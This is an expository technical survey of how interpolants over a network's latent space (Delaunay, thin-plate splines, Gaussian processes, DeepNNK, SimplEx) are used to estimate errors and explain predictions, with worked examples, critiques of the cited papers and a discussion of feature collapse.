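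In the example, the steepest slope between any two of the three corners is 10, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), but the function 10 + 3x + 9y + x² + y² has a slope of 11.4 at (0, 1). A finite sample can never give a slope steeper than the true L, and it will usually give a gentler one, because the steepest stretch of the function is unlikely to run exactly from one training point to another. A narrow spike between the training points would not affect the estimate of L at all. The error estimate calculated from it is still usually too high in practice, because it assumes that the function might climb at its steepest rate all the way from the training points to the query.

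### Exact fitting when the values contain noise

Many neural networks fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Statisticians long distrusted interpolants, functions that pass exactly through their data, because an interpolant reproduces any error in a training value and spreads it to the surrounding region. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook that rejects one procedure because it may produce a function that interpolates "and hence is not a reasonable estimate". Chang and colleagues cite Belkin's work as evidence that exact fitting can be safe.

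Belkin and colleagues analysed the same scheme as the Delaunay interpolant, a weighted average over the corners of a simplex. Suppose each training value is the true average at that point plus random noise. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the value of the closest training point, copies all of that point's noise. A simplex averages the noise of d + 1 points. For a query placed at random in the simplex, the remaining error, measured as an average square, is

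2/(d + 2) × (variance of the noise).

This is a third of the noise variance in four dimensions and an eleventh in 20. The benefit can be even greater for classification. Suppose every corner of a simplex should have the label 0, but noise has changed one corner's label to 1. In ten dimensions, the nearest-neighbour rule gives the wrong answer in about a tenth of the simplex. If the interpolant answers 1 only where its average exceeds one half, it is wrong in 1/1,024 of the simplex.

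Belkin and colleagues call this a "blessing of dimensionality", but they add that it does not remove the usual curse of dimensionality. Their full error bound has further terms for queries outside the convex hull and for the size of the simplices. These terms vanish only as the number of training points goes to infinity, and they shrink very slowly in high dimensions. The proof also assumes that the points are spread evenly over a convex region, though it would be enough for their density to stay above some positive minimum. The theory therefore answers the objection that fitting noise must ruin an interpolant, but it does not show that a few thousand latent points are enough.

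More data doesn't remove the remaining noise. Belkin and colleagues describe another interpolating rule that does approach the true averages, at the best possible rate. It takes a weighted average of nearby training points, and a point's weight grows without limit as the query approaches it. They also argue that any classifier that fits noisy labels exactly must have small pockets of wrong answers around the mislabelled points. With enough data, these pockets take up almost no space but almost any input has one nearby, so they are hard to find by random testing and easy to find by deliberate search.

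### Thin-plate splines

A Delaunay surface has a crease along every edge. A thin-plate spline is smooth, like a thin sheet of metal bent to pass through the training values, and every training point contributes to every prediction:

prediction = a + b · q + Σ cᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the distance from the query to training point i. The coefficients come from a set of linear equations that make the formula exact at every training point, with the extra conditions Σ cᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0.

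With only the three original points, these conditions force every cᵢ to zero, so the spline is the same flat surface as the Delaunay interpolant and predicts 13.8. Adding the fourth point, with value 30 at (1, 1), gives a = 8.5, b = (7, 13), and c = 2.16 for the two corners on one diagonal and −2.16 for the two on the other. The prediction is then 14.3, between the two Delaunay answers of 13.8 and 15.0, and it would change only slightly if the fourth point moved slightly.

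The smoothness makes the prediction harder to interpret. The function r² log r is zero at a distance of 0, negative up to a distance of 1, and then positive and growing, so a distant training point can contribute more than a near one. The function therefore doesn't measure similarity, and a reader can't use the contributions to see which examples mattered. For the same reason, predictions can grow without bound outside the convex hull of the training points. Solving the equations also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, although Chang and colleagues' datasets were small enough that this didn't matter.

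For the error, they start from a known result,

|f(q) − prediction| ≤ C · ‖f‖ · h · √log(1/h),

where h, between 0 and 1, measures how widely spaced the training points are, and ‖f‖ measures how sharply f bends. The constants C and ‖f‖ are unknown in almost any real problem, so Chang and colleagues replace their product with the Lipschitz constant L, giving the estimate L · h · √log(1/h). Their preprint prints log h in this last formula. That must be a slip, because log h is negative when h is below 1 and has no real square root. With the correct sign, the estimate is 0.15 × L at h = 0.1 and 0.09 × L at h = 0.05.

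No theorem justifies replacing C‖f‖ with L. The resulting number has a plausible size and shrinks at the right rate as the data become denser, but it isn't a rigorous bound, even if L is known exactly.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, it assumes that the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and that the values at two points are more strongly correlated the closer together the points are. The training values then narrow down the possible functions. The average of those that remain is the prediction,

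prediction = m + Σ cᵢ exp(−rᵢ²/τ),

where m is the mean of the training values and τ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The spread of the remaining functions gives the error estimate. Its variance is

variance = s² · (1 − kᵀK⁻¹k),

where s² is the variance of the function's values, K is the matrix of correlations between training points, and k lists the correlations between the query and each training point. Chang and colleagues take two standard deviations either side of the prediction, which would be a 95% interval if the assumptions held.

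In the four-point example, with s² set to the variance of the four values, the prediction is 12.9 ± 5.1 for τ = 1 and 16.2 ± 14.5 for τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the training points are so weakly correlated with the query that the prediction moves most of the way back to the overall mean of 18.5.

If τ is too large, the rows of K become almost identical and a computer can't solve the equations reliably. If it is too small, the training points provide almost no information about the gaps between them. Many statisticians add a small number to the diagonal of K to make the equations easier to solve, but Chang and colleagues did not do this because the function would no longer pass exactly through the data. They used a standard program to find the τ that made the training values most probable, and avoided the further tuning that specialists often do because a carefully tuned check would also have to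 be verified.

The factor exp(−rᵢ²/τ) measures similarity, unlike the spline's r² log r. Far outside the convex hull, the prediction returns to the mean with a wide interval, which is sensible when there is no data nearby. The weak point is the variance formula, which depends on where the training points are but uses their values only through s² and τ. If a function changes slowly in one region and rapidly in another, the interval will be equally wide in both, provided the points are equally dense.

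### Tests on a function with known values

Chang and colleagues tested the three formulas, together with a neural network, on a function whose true value they could calculate anywhere. For a point x with d coordinates between −1 and 1, it is

f(x) = ½ · [ (1/d) Σ zⱼ² − Π cos(2πωzⱼ) ], with zⱼ = xⱼ − ½.

The symbol Π means the product over all coordinates. When ω = 0, the cosines all equal 1 and f is a smooth bowl. When ω = 1, each cosine completes two waves across the region. In one set of tests, the team fixed d at 5 and used from 256 to 16,384 training points. In another, they used 8,192 points and raised d to 20. They repeated each test with five random datasets and averaged the results.

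For queries inside the data in five dimensions, the error estimates compared with the actual errors as follows:

| Interpolant | Estimate for the smooth bowl | Estimate for the fast-varying function |
|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | 10 to 100 times too high | 10 to 100 times too high |
| Thin-plate spline | up to about 100,000 times too high | close to the actual error |
| Gaussian process | fairly close to the actual error | up to about 100,000 times too low |

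For validation, an error estimate that is too low is much more dangerous than one that is too high. The Gaussian process gave its most misleading intervals where it predicted worst, and an engineer who did not already know how fast the function varied would have had no warning. The likely cause is that the function varies quickly compared with the spacing of the data. In five dimensions, 16,384 points amount to only about seven along each axis, or between three and four per wave. Chang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the function not meeting the method's smoothness assumptions, but a function made of squares and cosines is as smooth as a function can be.

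The Delaunay estimate never fell below the actual error in these tests, but it was very loose. At queries outside the data, it was at least 1,000 times too high. It also did not improve as the team added training points. Chang and colleagues see a small advantage in this, since an estimate from part of a dataset may then serve for the whole. However, the estimate also fails to reflect any accuracy gained from more data.

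On the bowl, which is a smooth function, the two smooth formulas were the most accurate. With the most training points, the errors of the spline and the Gaussian process were about 1,000 times smaller than those of the Delaunay interpolant and the network. This advantage shrank for the fast-varying function and for queries outside the data. In the worst case, which combined the two, the Gaussian process became less accurate as the team added data, because its correlations faded over shorter distances and the data had little influence on its predictions in the outer region.

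The test results are less general than they appear, because every query was at one of two distances from the centre of the region. Queries "inside" the data were exactly 0.1 from the centre. At the centre, each cosine in the fast-varying function equals −1, so the product is 1 or −1, its greatest possible size. At a random training point, the average size of the product is about 0.64 to the power d, which is 0.1 in five dimensions and 0.0001 in 20. In 20 dimensions the training data therefore contain almost no trace of the peak near the queries, and no method could have predicted it from them. Queries "outside" the data were at a distance of 2 from the centre. With more than four dimensions, some points at that distance lie within the region the training data came from, although they may still be outside the convex hull of the data.

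Another test squeezed the data along some axes much more than others. The Delaunay error hardly changed, with or without rescaling the axes afterwards, while the smooth formulas were much less accurate on the squeezed data. Chang and colleagues explain that the Delaunay construction does not depend on scaling, which is true if all axes shrink by the same factor. Squeezing a single axis can change which points share a simplex, so similar accuracy in this test doesn't mean that the predictions came from the same examples. In the wing study, where the latent coordinates have no natural scale, the Gaussian process did far worse than the other formulas during validation.

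### Why the network behaved like the Delaunay interpolant

The network's errors were close to the Delaunay interpolant's throughout these tests, and Chang and colleagues say this was to be expected. Both functions consist of flat pieces joined at their edges. Each of the network's rectified linear units either passes on its input or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output changes at a constant slope. The slope changes where a unit switches.

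The interpolant and the network can disagree between training points even though both are piecewise linear, because Delaunay creases run between training points while a network's creases can fall wherever training puts them. If the training values are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, the interpolant predicts 0.5 at x = 0.5. A network with a single unit, max(0, 2x − 1), also fits both values exactly, but it predicts 0 there because it stays at zero until halfway and then climbs twice as steeply. The evidence that the two have similar errors is experimental, and comes from networks of one size on one family of functions.

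The comparison favored the networks because, for each problem, the team trained 100 of them, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

The learning rate reported for that training, 10⁻⁸, can hardly be right. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the paper describes its settings as the ones recommended for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. But the default learning rate for *MLPRegressor*, the scikit-learn program the team used, is 0.001. The documentation lists 10⁻⁸ as the default for epsilon, which keeps the calculation numerically stable. Adam, the training method they used, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Even with 16,384 examples in batches of 20, and the default limit of 200 passes through the data, a rate of 10⁻⁸ would move a weight by less than 0.002 in total.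 The network would stay almost as random as it began and could not have matched the interpolant. The team probably confused the two settings.

### Testing whether there are enough data

None of the three error estimates reliably shows whether the training points are dense enough to capture the function at all. *The Delaunay Density Diagnostic* (Gillette and Kur, 2022) addresses this problem with a test that builds Delaunay interpolants from increasingly dense samples and measures how quickly the interpolants converge.

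If all the distances between training points halve, then ‖q − x₀‖, k and σ also halve, and both terms of the error bound above fall to a quarter. So once the samples are dense enough to follow the function's ups and downs, each halving of the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. If the error falls much more slowly, either the samples are too sparse to show the features that matter or the values are mostly noise. This test uses only the rate at which the error falls, so it doesn't require knowing γ or L.

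The obstacle is the amount of data needed, because halving the spacing in four dimensions takes 16 times as many points. Chang and colleagues had 5,553 wing images for training, so a sample with twice the spacing would contain about 350 of them, and one with four times the spacing about 20. Smaller changes in spacing need fewer points, but they make it harder to tell fast improvement from slow.

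## The case for examples: predictions as mixtures of training cases

A Delaunay prediction comes with a handful of training examples as a by-product of the formula. Other researchers made the examples the main point. They think the best explanation of a prediction is the set of training cases nearest to the input in one of the network's hidden layers, because a doctor or an engineer can judge whether those cases are comparable to the input.

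*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) applied this idea to every layer of a network. The method finds the 75 training images closest to a new image at each layer and counts how many have a different label from the proposed answer. The answer's credibility is the share of set-aside labelled images that had at least as many disagreeing neighbours. Accuracy hardly changed (99.1% on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for the network alone), but credibility was much lower than the network's own confidence on unfamiliar inputs. When a network trained on digits received pictures of letters, its confidence averaged 33% and the credibility averaged 6%.

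The neighbours also helped to diagnose an error. A widely used network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers saw this as a sign of racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed seven Black and three white players, with a ball in the air much like the one in the photograph. These images raised the possibility that the ball had contributed to the error, so Papernot and McDaniel tested this by cropping it out. The label changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players against green backgrounds. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that both the ball and skin colour had contributed to the error.

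Few people will look through 75 images per layer, and many of the nearest ones may be almost identical.

### Choosing neighbours by regression

Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020), in *DeepNNK*, replaced a network's last layer with an interpolant that discards redundant neighbours. NNK stands for non-negative kernel regression. A kernel is a measure of similarity, and theirs compares the directions of two latent points:

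K(a, b) = ½ · (1 + cosine of the angle between a and b).

It is 1 for points in the same direction, 0.5 for points at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. A function of this kind equals an inner product φ(a) · φ(b) in some other space, so a program can do regression in that space using only the similarities. DeepNNK works in three steps:

1. Find the k training points nearest to the query q, often 50 in the experiments.
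2. Find the weights θᵢ ≥ 0 that best rebuild the query from these points, by minimising ‖φ(q) − Σ θᵢφ(xᵢ)‖². Most of the weights come out as zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their total, wᵢ = θᵢ / Σθ, and predict Σ wᵢyᵢ from the true values yᵢ.

Suppose the query has a similarity of 0.9 to training point j and 0.8 to training point k. If the weights were simply proportional to similarity, they would be 0.53 and 0.47 wherever the two points lay. In the regression, the similarity between j and k matters too. On its own, j gets a weight of 0.9, which leaves φ(q) − 0.9φ(j) unexplained. Point k can reduce this remainder only if it points in a similar direction, which requires

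K_qk − K_qj · K_jk > 0.

If j and k have a similarity of 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.95 = −0.055, so k gets zero weight and j alone determines the prediction. If their similarity is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.35 and both get positive weight, 0.67 for j and 0.47 for k, or 0.59 and 0.41 after normalising. The squared error of the reconstruction falls from 0.19 with j alone to 0.03 with both. If the value is 10 at j and 20 at k, the prediction is 10 at a similarity of 0.95 and 14.1 at 0.5.

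The angles between the points explain this. Point j is 37° from the query and point k is 53° from it. When the similarity between j and k is 0.5, they are 90° apart with the query between them, so each contributes something the other lacks. When the similarity is 0.95, they are only 26° apart and lie on much the same side of the query.

Point j has to meet the same condition with the names swapped. Together, the two conditions give the rule for keeping both neighbours:

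K_jk < K_qj / K_qk < 1 / K_jk.

In the example, the middle ratio is 1.125, which is between 0.5 and 2 but not between 0.95 and 1.05. Shekkizhar and Ortega's preprint gives the right-hand limit as 1/K_qk. This must be a slip, because swapping the two neighbours should not change the rule, and a limit of 1/0.8 = 1.25 would wrongly keep both points in the first case. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct limit.

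Applying the rule to every pair of candidates leaves a set of neighbours that forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape, around the query. The number of neighbours depends on how the data points are arranged, whereas a Delaunay simplex always has d + 1 corners.

### Four sources of error

Shekkizhar and Ortega adapted the error analysis that Belkin and colleagues had made for simplices. For values between 0 and 1, their limit on the average squared difference between the prediction and the true average is, leaving out the signs for averaging,

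P(outside) + A²δ^(2α) + 2A′δ^(α′)/(k̂ + 1) + 2V/(k̂ + 1),

where k̂ is the number of neighbours that survive the regression and δ is the greatest width of the polytope they form. The terms cover four ways of going wrong:

- **Extrapolation.** P(outside) is the probability that a new input falls outside the convex hull of the training points. The theory guarantees nothing there, so it counts the error as 1, the largest possible.
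- **Change in the function.** A and α describe its smoothness. If α is 1, A is a Lipschitz constant, and the error grows with the square of the polytope's width.
- **Change in the noise.** A′ and α′ describe how quickly the noise level can vary across the polytope.
- **The noise itself.** V is its variance, and averaging over more neighbours reduces its effect. With d + 1 neighbours this term is 2V/(d + 2), the same as for a simplex.

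Extra neighbours average out more noise but can make the polytope wider. Shekkizhar and Ortega argue that simplices become very wide in high dimensions, so a compact polytope may do better even with fewer corners. In their proof, they assume there is only one neighbour as the data become infinitely dense, so the noise term is V, no better than for the nearest-neighbour rule.

The limit has a serious flaw with the paper's kernel. The convex hull is defined in the space of φ, where every point has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. Any mixture of different points on a sphere falls inside the sphere, so a new point is outside the hull unless it has exactly the same direction as a training point. P(outside) is therefore practically 1, and the limit guarantees only that values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Measuring δ from the query to its neighbours would fix this, because the hull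 would no longer be necessary. The last two terms also assume that the weights vary as they would for a query placed at random in a simplex, and nothing in the regression ensures that. The four terms are a good list of what can go wrong, but an engineer could not calculate a trustworthy error from them.

### Finding overfitted networks and unusual images

An interpolant reproduces its own training values, so its training error is uninformative. Shekkizhar and Ortega instead predicted each training image from the others and compared the resulting error with the network's training error. They took a higher error for the interpolant as a sign that the network had overfitted, a lower one as a sign of underfitting, and similar errors as a sign of a good model.

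They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three versions of a seven-layer network. The first had 32 channels per convolution layer and two safeguards against overfitting: random image flips and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The second had only 16 channels, and the third had 32 but no safeguards. The comparison separated the three as expected. DeepNNK also classified about as well as the network's last layer and improved slightly as k grew, while a weighted average over all k neighbours got worse.

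This was not a demanding test, since the three networks differed little in test error. Leaving an image out of the interpolant also does not remove it from the encoder's training. The encoder has already learned to put that image near others with the same label, so the error may come out too low. Shekkizhar and Ortega prove that the probability of this error differing from the true one by more than ε is at most

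2e^(−Nε²/18) + 6e^(−Nε³/(108k̂(2 + γ))),

where N is the number of training points and γ is the most points that can share one nearest neighbour. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a difference of 0.2, the formula gives more than 1 even if k̂ and γ are both 1, so it rules nothing out. The evidence for the method is experimental. *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (2021) later used the interpolation error of separate channels to decide when to stop training, which frees the images that would otherwise be set aside for validation.

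Shekkizhar and Ortega also examined the neighbours and found that some test images had near-duplicates in the training set, which makes correct answers on those images less impressive. With a larger network, DeepNNK classified 97.3% of test images correctly, about the same as the original network. In that larger network, computer-generated images and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, had fewer neighbours on average than real photographs. Shekkizhar and Ortega conjecture that such images fall in regions that few training images span. They compared the distributions but did not test whether the number of neighbours could identify individual generated or adversarial images. A low number is also ambiguous, because they argue that the number falls to one where data are dense.

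### Mixtures of a chosen corpus

In SimplEx, the method of Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, the user decides which examples are available. A doctor might choose patients they have treated. This collection is the corpus, and it need not come from the training data. The network maps each corpus example to a latent point h_c and the new patient to h. SimplEx then finds the mixture closest to h:

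minimise ‖h − Σ w_c h_c‖, subject to Σ w_c = 1 and every w_c ≥ 0.

The result, ĥ, is the point in the corpus's convex hull closest to h. The distance between them, r = ‖h − ĥ‖, is the residual, and a large residual indicates that the corpus cannot explain this patient.

SimplEx requires a linear head, apart from a final conversion of scores into probabilities. The head's output for the mixture is then the same mixture of its outputs for the corpus examples, and

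|head(h) − head(ĥ)| ≤ ‖head‖ · r,

where ‖head‖ is the most by which the head can magnify a distance. With the three points from the Delaunay example as the corpus and a new patient at (0.8, 0.6), the nearest mixture is again (0.6, 0.4), and the residual is 0.28. If the head computes 3 times the first coordinate plus 4 times the second, ‖head‖ is 5 and the limit is 1.41. The network's actual output is 4.8 and the mixture gives 3.4, a difference of 1.4.

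This limit applies to the network's output, which may itself be wrong. SimplEx describes the network because it mixes the network's outputs for the corpus examples, whereas DeepNNK and the Delaunay interpolant mix true values. If the network is wrong about a patient and about every similar patient in the corpus, SimplEx will reproduce the error with a small residual. The doctor can notice this only by comparing the network's predictions for the corpus patients with their actual outcomes.

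The mixture may also not be unique. Suppose a corpus contains h₁, h₂ and their midpoint h₃. The point 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ is also 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₃, so one exact mixture includes h₂ and another leaves it out. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the mixture is unique if no corpus point is a combination of the others with weights summing to 1, but a corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most d + 1 members. Their medical and digit networks had d = 50, which allows 51 examples, but the corpora had 100 to 1,000. The Delaunay rule settles such ties by favouring corners close to the query, while SimplEx takes whichever mixture its optimiser reaches when started from equal weights.

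### From examples back to features

A doctor who learns that a new patient resembles two earlier ones will want to know in what respect. Crabbé and colleagues answer this by starting from a baseline input x⁰, such as a black image or an average patient, and moving in a straight line to the corpus example x^c. Along the way, they add up how much each input feature i moves the latent point:

jᵢ = (xᵢ^c − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt,

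where g is the encoder and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. They call jᵢ the integrated Jacobian. The next step measures how far it goes in the direction of the new patient:

pᵢ = (h − h⁰) · jᵢ / ‖h − h⁰‖².

When the mixture is exact, the values of pᵢ, each multiplied by its example's weight, add up to 1 over all features and examples.

For example, an encoder might compute one latent number, z = 2 × age + marker, where both features are differences from the average patient. Corpus patient A has age 1 and marker 1, so z = 3. Patient B has age 1 and marker −1, so z = 1. A new patient with z = 2 is half A and half B in latent space. As fractions of the new patient's z, the contributions are 0.5 from A's age, 0.25 from A's marker, 0.5 from B's age and −0.25 from B's marker. The marker contributions cancel, so age accounts for the whole difference in z between the new patient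 and the average patient.

The calculation uses the features of the corpus patients, but for the new patient it uses only the latent point. A patient of average age with a marker of 2 also has z = 2 and would get the same explanation, even though their age contributed nothing to z.

To test the method, Crabbé and colleagues took 500 images of handwritten digits as a corpus and blacked out the pixels that the method ranked as most important. When they blacked out a small number of pixels, the residual rose more than it did with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, an established method that attributes a network's output to its input features. With larger numbers of pixels, the two methods did equally well.

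### How accurate the mixtures are

Crabbé and colleagues measured precision with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average. They tested a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 American patients, and one that recognises digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. For both networks, R² was close to 1 for the latent points and the outputs, and stopped improving at about five examples per mixture. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse beyond a small number of neighbours, because they included irrelevant ones.

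A third competitor, the representer theorem, writes a network's output as a sum over its training examples. It did very badly, with an R² of about −66 million for the patients and −7.2 for the digits. Crabbé and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes the sum covers the whole training set and that training has fully converged. They gave it only the corpus, so the result is weak evidence about the theorem. The method also requires a penalty during training, which reduced the digit network's accuracy from over 99% to between 94% and 96%.

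The residual did well at picking out unfamiliar inputs. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, and ranked all 200 by their residuals from an American corpus. British patients appeared earlier in this ranking than in rankings based on nearest neighbours, though the separation was imperfect because some Americans closely resembled them. SimplEx also did best at finding artificial time series that oscillated when the training series had not. It was no better than nearest neighbours at finding handwritten letters among digits.

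In each of these tests, the method only had to rank a set of inputs, half of which were outliers, but a doctor with a single patient needs to know how large a residual is too large. The tests also measured how well the method identified where an input came from, not whether the prediction was wrong. Two British patients whose outcomes the network got wrong show why that difference matters. For one, the mixtures from both an American and a British corpus consisted mostly of patients whom the network had also misjudged, so a doctor using either corpus would have had a warning. For the other, the American corpus produced a mixture of very similar patients whose outcomes the network had predicted correctly. Only the British corpus gave reason to doubt the prediction, because an American corpus could not show that similar patients fare differently in Britain.

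### Who picks the examples, and what happens outside the hull

| Method | Who or what picks the examples | Number used | What it combines | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay interpolant | The circle rule, from all training points | Up to d + 1 | True values | Uses the nearest point of the hull |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Distance at each layer | 75 per layer | Counts of labels | Still uses 75 neighbours; credibility falls if their labels disagree |
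| DeepNNK | Regression on the k nearest training points | Varies with the data | True values | Rescales the weights and predicts as usual |
| SimplEx | The user, then an optimiser | About five were enough | The network's outputs | Uses the nearest point of the hull and gives the distance |

Rescaling the weights hides useful information. If a query has one surviving neighbour, the prediction is the same whether their similarity is 0.9 or 0.6. The regression error, however, rises from 0.19 to 0.64, and Shekkizhar and Ortega suggest using it to detect distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) applies the same regression to that problem, but with learned cluster centres as the neighbours. Those centres are weighted averages of many inputs, so a reader can no longer inspect real cases.

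### Whether examples help people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most, and others saw the three training images from the predicted class that were nearest in a hidden layer.

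For everyday objects and animals, people who saw examples were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence and 72.6% for those who saw heatmaps from GradCAM, a standard method. For dog breeds, examples reduced people's accuracy (57.2% compared with 61.7%). The neighbours of a mislabelled dog were often of such a similar breed that a lay person could not tell the difference, so they seemed to confirm the error.

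Two thirds of the labels in this study were wrong, half of them because of adversarial changes to the image. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with examples scored 82.9%. The network alone, with its labels accepted above a confidence threshold, scored 81.1%. Examples therefore helped with ordinary mistakes but did harm on adversarial images. In a much smaller test on everyday images, six machine learning researchers with examples scored 76.7% and five with heatmaps scored 68.0%.

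All the examples came from the predicted class, so they could not show an alternative answer. *PCNN* (2023) showed people one neighbour from each of several likely bird classes, and reports that this improved their accuracy. Interpolants have an advantage because they pick neighbours without regard to the predicted class, and conflicting values among those neighbours suggest that the prediction may be wrong.

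People's opinions of examples are a poor guide to their usefulness. *EUCA* (2021) describes a study of 1,150 players of an online drawing game in which similar examples made people feel they understood the AI better and think it was more capable. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, concludes that examples and rules often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones. Another survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), includes a study in which examples and rules both improved decisions, with no significant difference between them.

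The evidence for SimplEx itself consists of clinicians' opinions. Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians one explanation, which described a patient whom the network predicted would die as a mixture of one who had died (66%) and one who had survived (34%). Nine agreed that it was important to know which features made patients similar, and six that the weights were important. The method's most distinctive feature is that users can choose the corpus, but only four clinicians thought it important to choose it themselves, and five disagreed. The clinicians made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether SimplEx would improve them.

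### Work since 2025

Language models have revived interest in choosing examples that do not repeat each other. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) selects examples to put in a model's prompt. After each choice, it subtracts what that example explains from the query's latent point and searches for the best match to the remainder, much as DeepNNK tests whether a second neighbour adds anything. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) scores small sets of training documents by how much they cover and how little they overlap. It does not test whether these sets help people, which it leaves to future user studies.

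*The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) makes the mixture part of the network. Selected layers pass on only a mixture of learned extreme cases, called archetypes. SimplEx calculates its weights after the prediction, but here the next layer receives the mixture itself, so the weights necessarily describe what the network used. Wedenborg and colleagues report little loss of performance. However, the archetypes are themselves blends, so a reader has to interpret each one using the real training images nearest to it.

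Most of these methods train the encoder with an ordinary head and use neighbours only after training. *SoftStep* (2025) trains the encoder together with a head that predicts from neighbours, so the latent space can adapt to that head.

Bolević and colleagues show how much the latent space matters. They trained a network to classify chemical compounds from their structure, then replaced its last layer with DeepNNK's regression. In one comparison, this raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7% when they used the version of the network that had done best on validation data, but the regression generally did worse than the original layer when they used the version from the end of training.

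## The objection that the encoder can mislead the interpolant

If the encoder has lost something that matters, no calculation on the latent points can recover it.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the true value is y = x₁ + 5x₂. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so the latent point is z = x₁. In all the training data x₂ is 0, so the training values lie on the line y = z and an interpolant fits them perfectly. For a new input (0.5, 1), the latent point is 0.5, so the interpolant predicts 0.5, but the true value is 5.5.

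The estimated error is zero because the Delaunay bound grows with γ, the rate at which the function's slope changes, and the slope never changes along the training data. Chang and colleagues use a looser estimate, which multiplies the steepest slope by distances in latent space. If (0.5, 0) is one of the training examples, that estimate and the variance of a Gaussian process are also zero there.

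A better formula would not help, because the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) share a latent point. Any formula that starts from latent points gives them the same prediction, which must be wrong by at least 2.5 for one of them. More training data of the same kind would only make the interpolant look more reliable. Comparing the interpolant with the network's head, as Chang and colleagues propose, would not reveal the error either. The head receives the same latent point, so if it has learned the same line, it also predicts 0.5, and both models are wrong by 5 for one of the inputs.

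Ordinary training could easily produce this encoder. Because x₂ is 0 in every training example, an autoencoder can reconstruct them all from z = x₁ + c·x₂, whatever the value of c. The reconstruction error therefore doesn't determine c, and the common penalty on large weights favours c = 0. If c were 3 instead, the new input would be encoded as z = 3.5, perhaps far outside the training points, which would give the engineer some warning.

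The objection is weaker when x₂ varies in the training data. Two training examples at z = 0.5 might then have the values 0.5 and 5.5. No function can pass through both, and the estimated slope between them is infinite, so the interpolant's failure is obvious. The dangerous inputs differ from the training data in a way that the training examples never differ from each other.

### Feature collapse

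Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same latent point. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, while developing a classifier called DUQ. For each class, DUQ keeps a centroid, which is a running average of the latent points of that class's training images. It measures uncertainty by the distance from a new image's latent point to the nearest centroid. Training pulls each training image towards the centroid of its class but does not control where images of anything else land, so they may land near a centroid too.

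To discourage this, the team added a penalty to the training:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)².

K_c is the image's similarity to the centroid of class c, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of these similarities changes with the pixels. The penalty applies when the sum changes too slowly or too fast. Penalizing only fast change did not work, since a constant function would incur no penalty.

Even the two-sided penalty cannot rule out collapse, because it controls only the length of a single gradient. The encoder z = x₁ has gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1 everywhere, so a penalty of this form on the encoder would be zero even though the encoder discards x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible and call their explanation of the penalty's success speculative.

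They also point out that ignoring a feature is sometimes right. In their example, only x₁ affects the class, and a new input has an x₂ of 1,000, far beyond anything in the training data. A doctor would want a warning if x₂ were a medical measurement, but the model should ignore x₂ if it were the temperature on a distant planet. You can't tell which case applies from the training data alone.

### Keeping distances in proportion

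Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, set out the condition that an encoder h should meet. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖,

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The right-hand side is the usual Lipschitz condition, which stops similar inputs from landing far apart. The left-hand side rules out collapse. Mathematicians call a function that meets both sides bi-Lipschitz.

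Their method, SNGP, replaces the head with a Gaussian process and builds the encoder from residual blocks, each of which outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). If two inputs a distance D apart always get corrections that differ by at most αD, with α below 1, then the corrections can't cancel the original difference. Each block keeps at least 1 − α of the distance and at most 1 + α times it, so n blocks give

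L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ.

With ten blocks and α = 0.5, a distance could still shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold. SNGP limits α with spectral normalisation, which scales down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a chosen cap.

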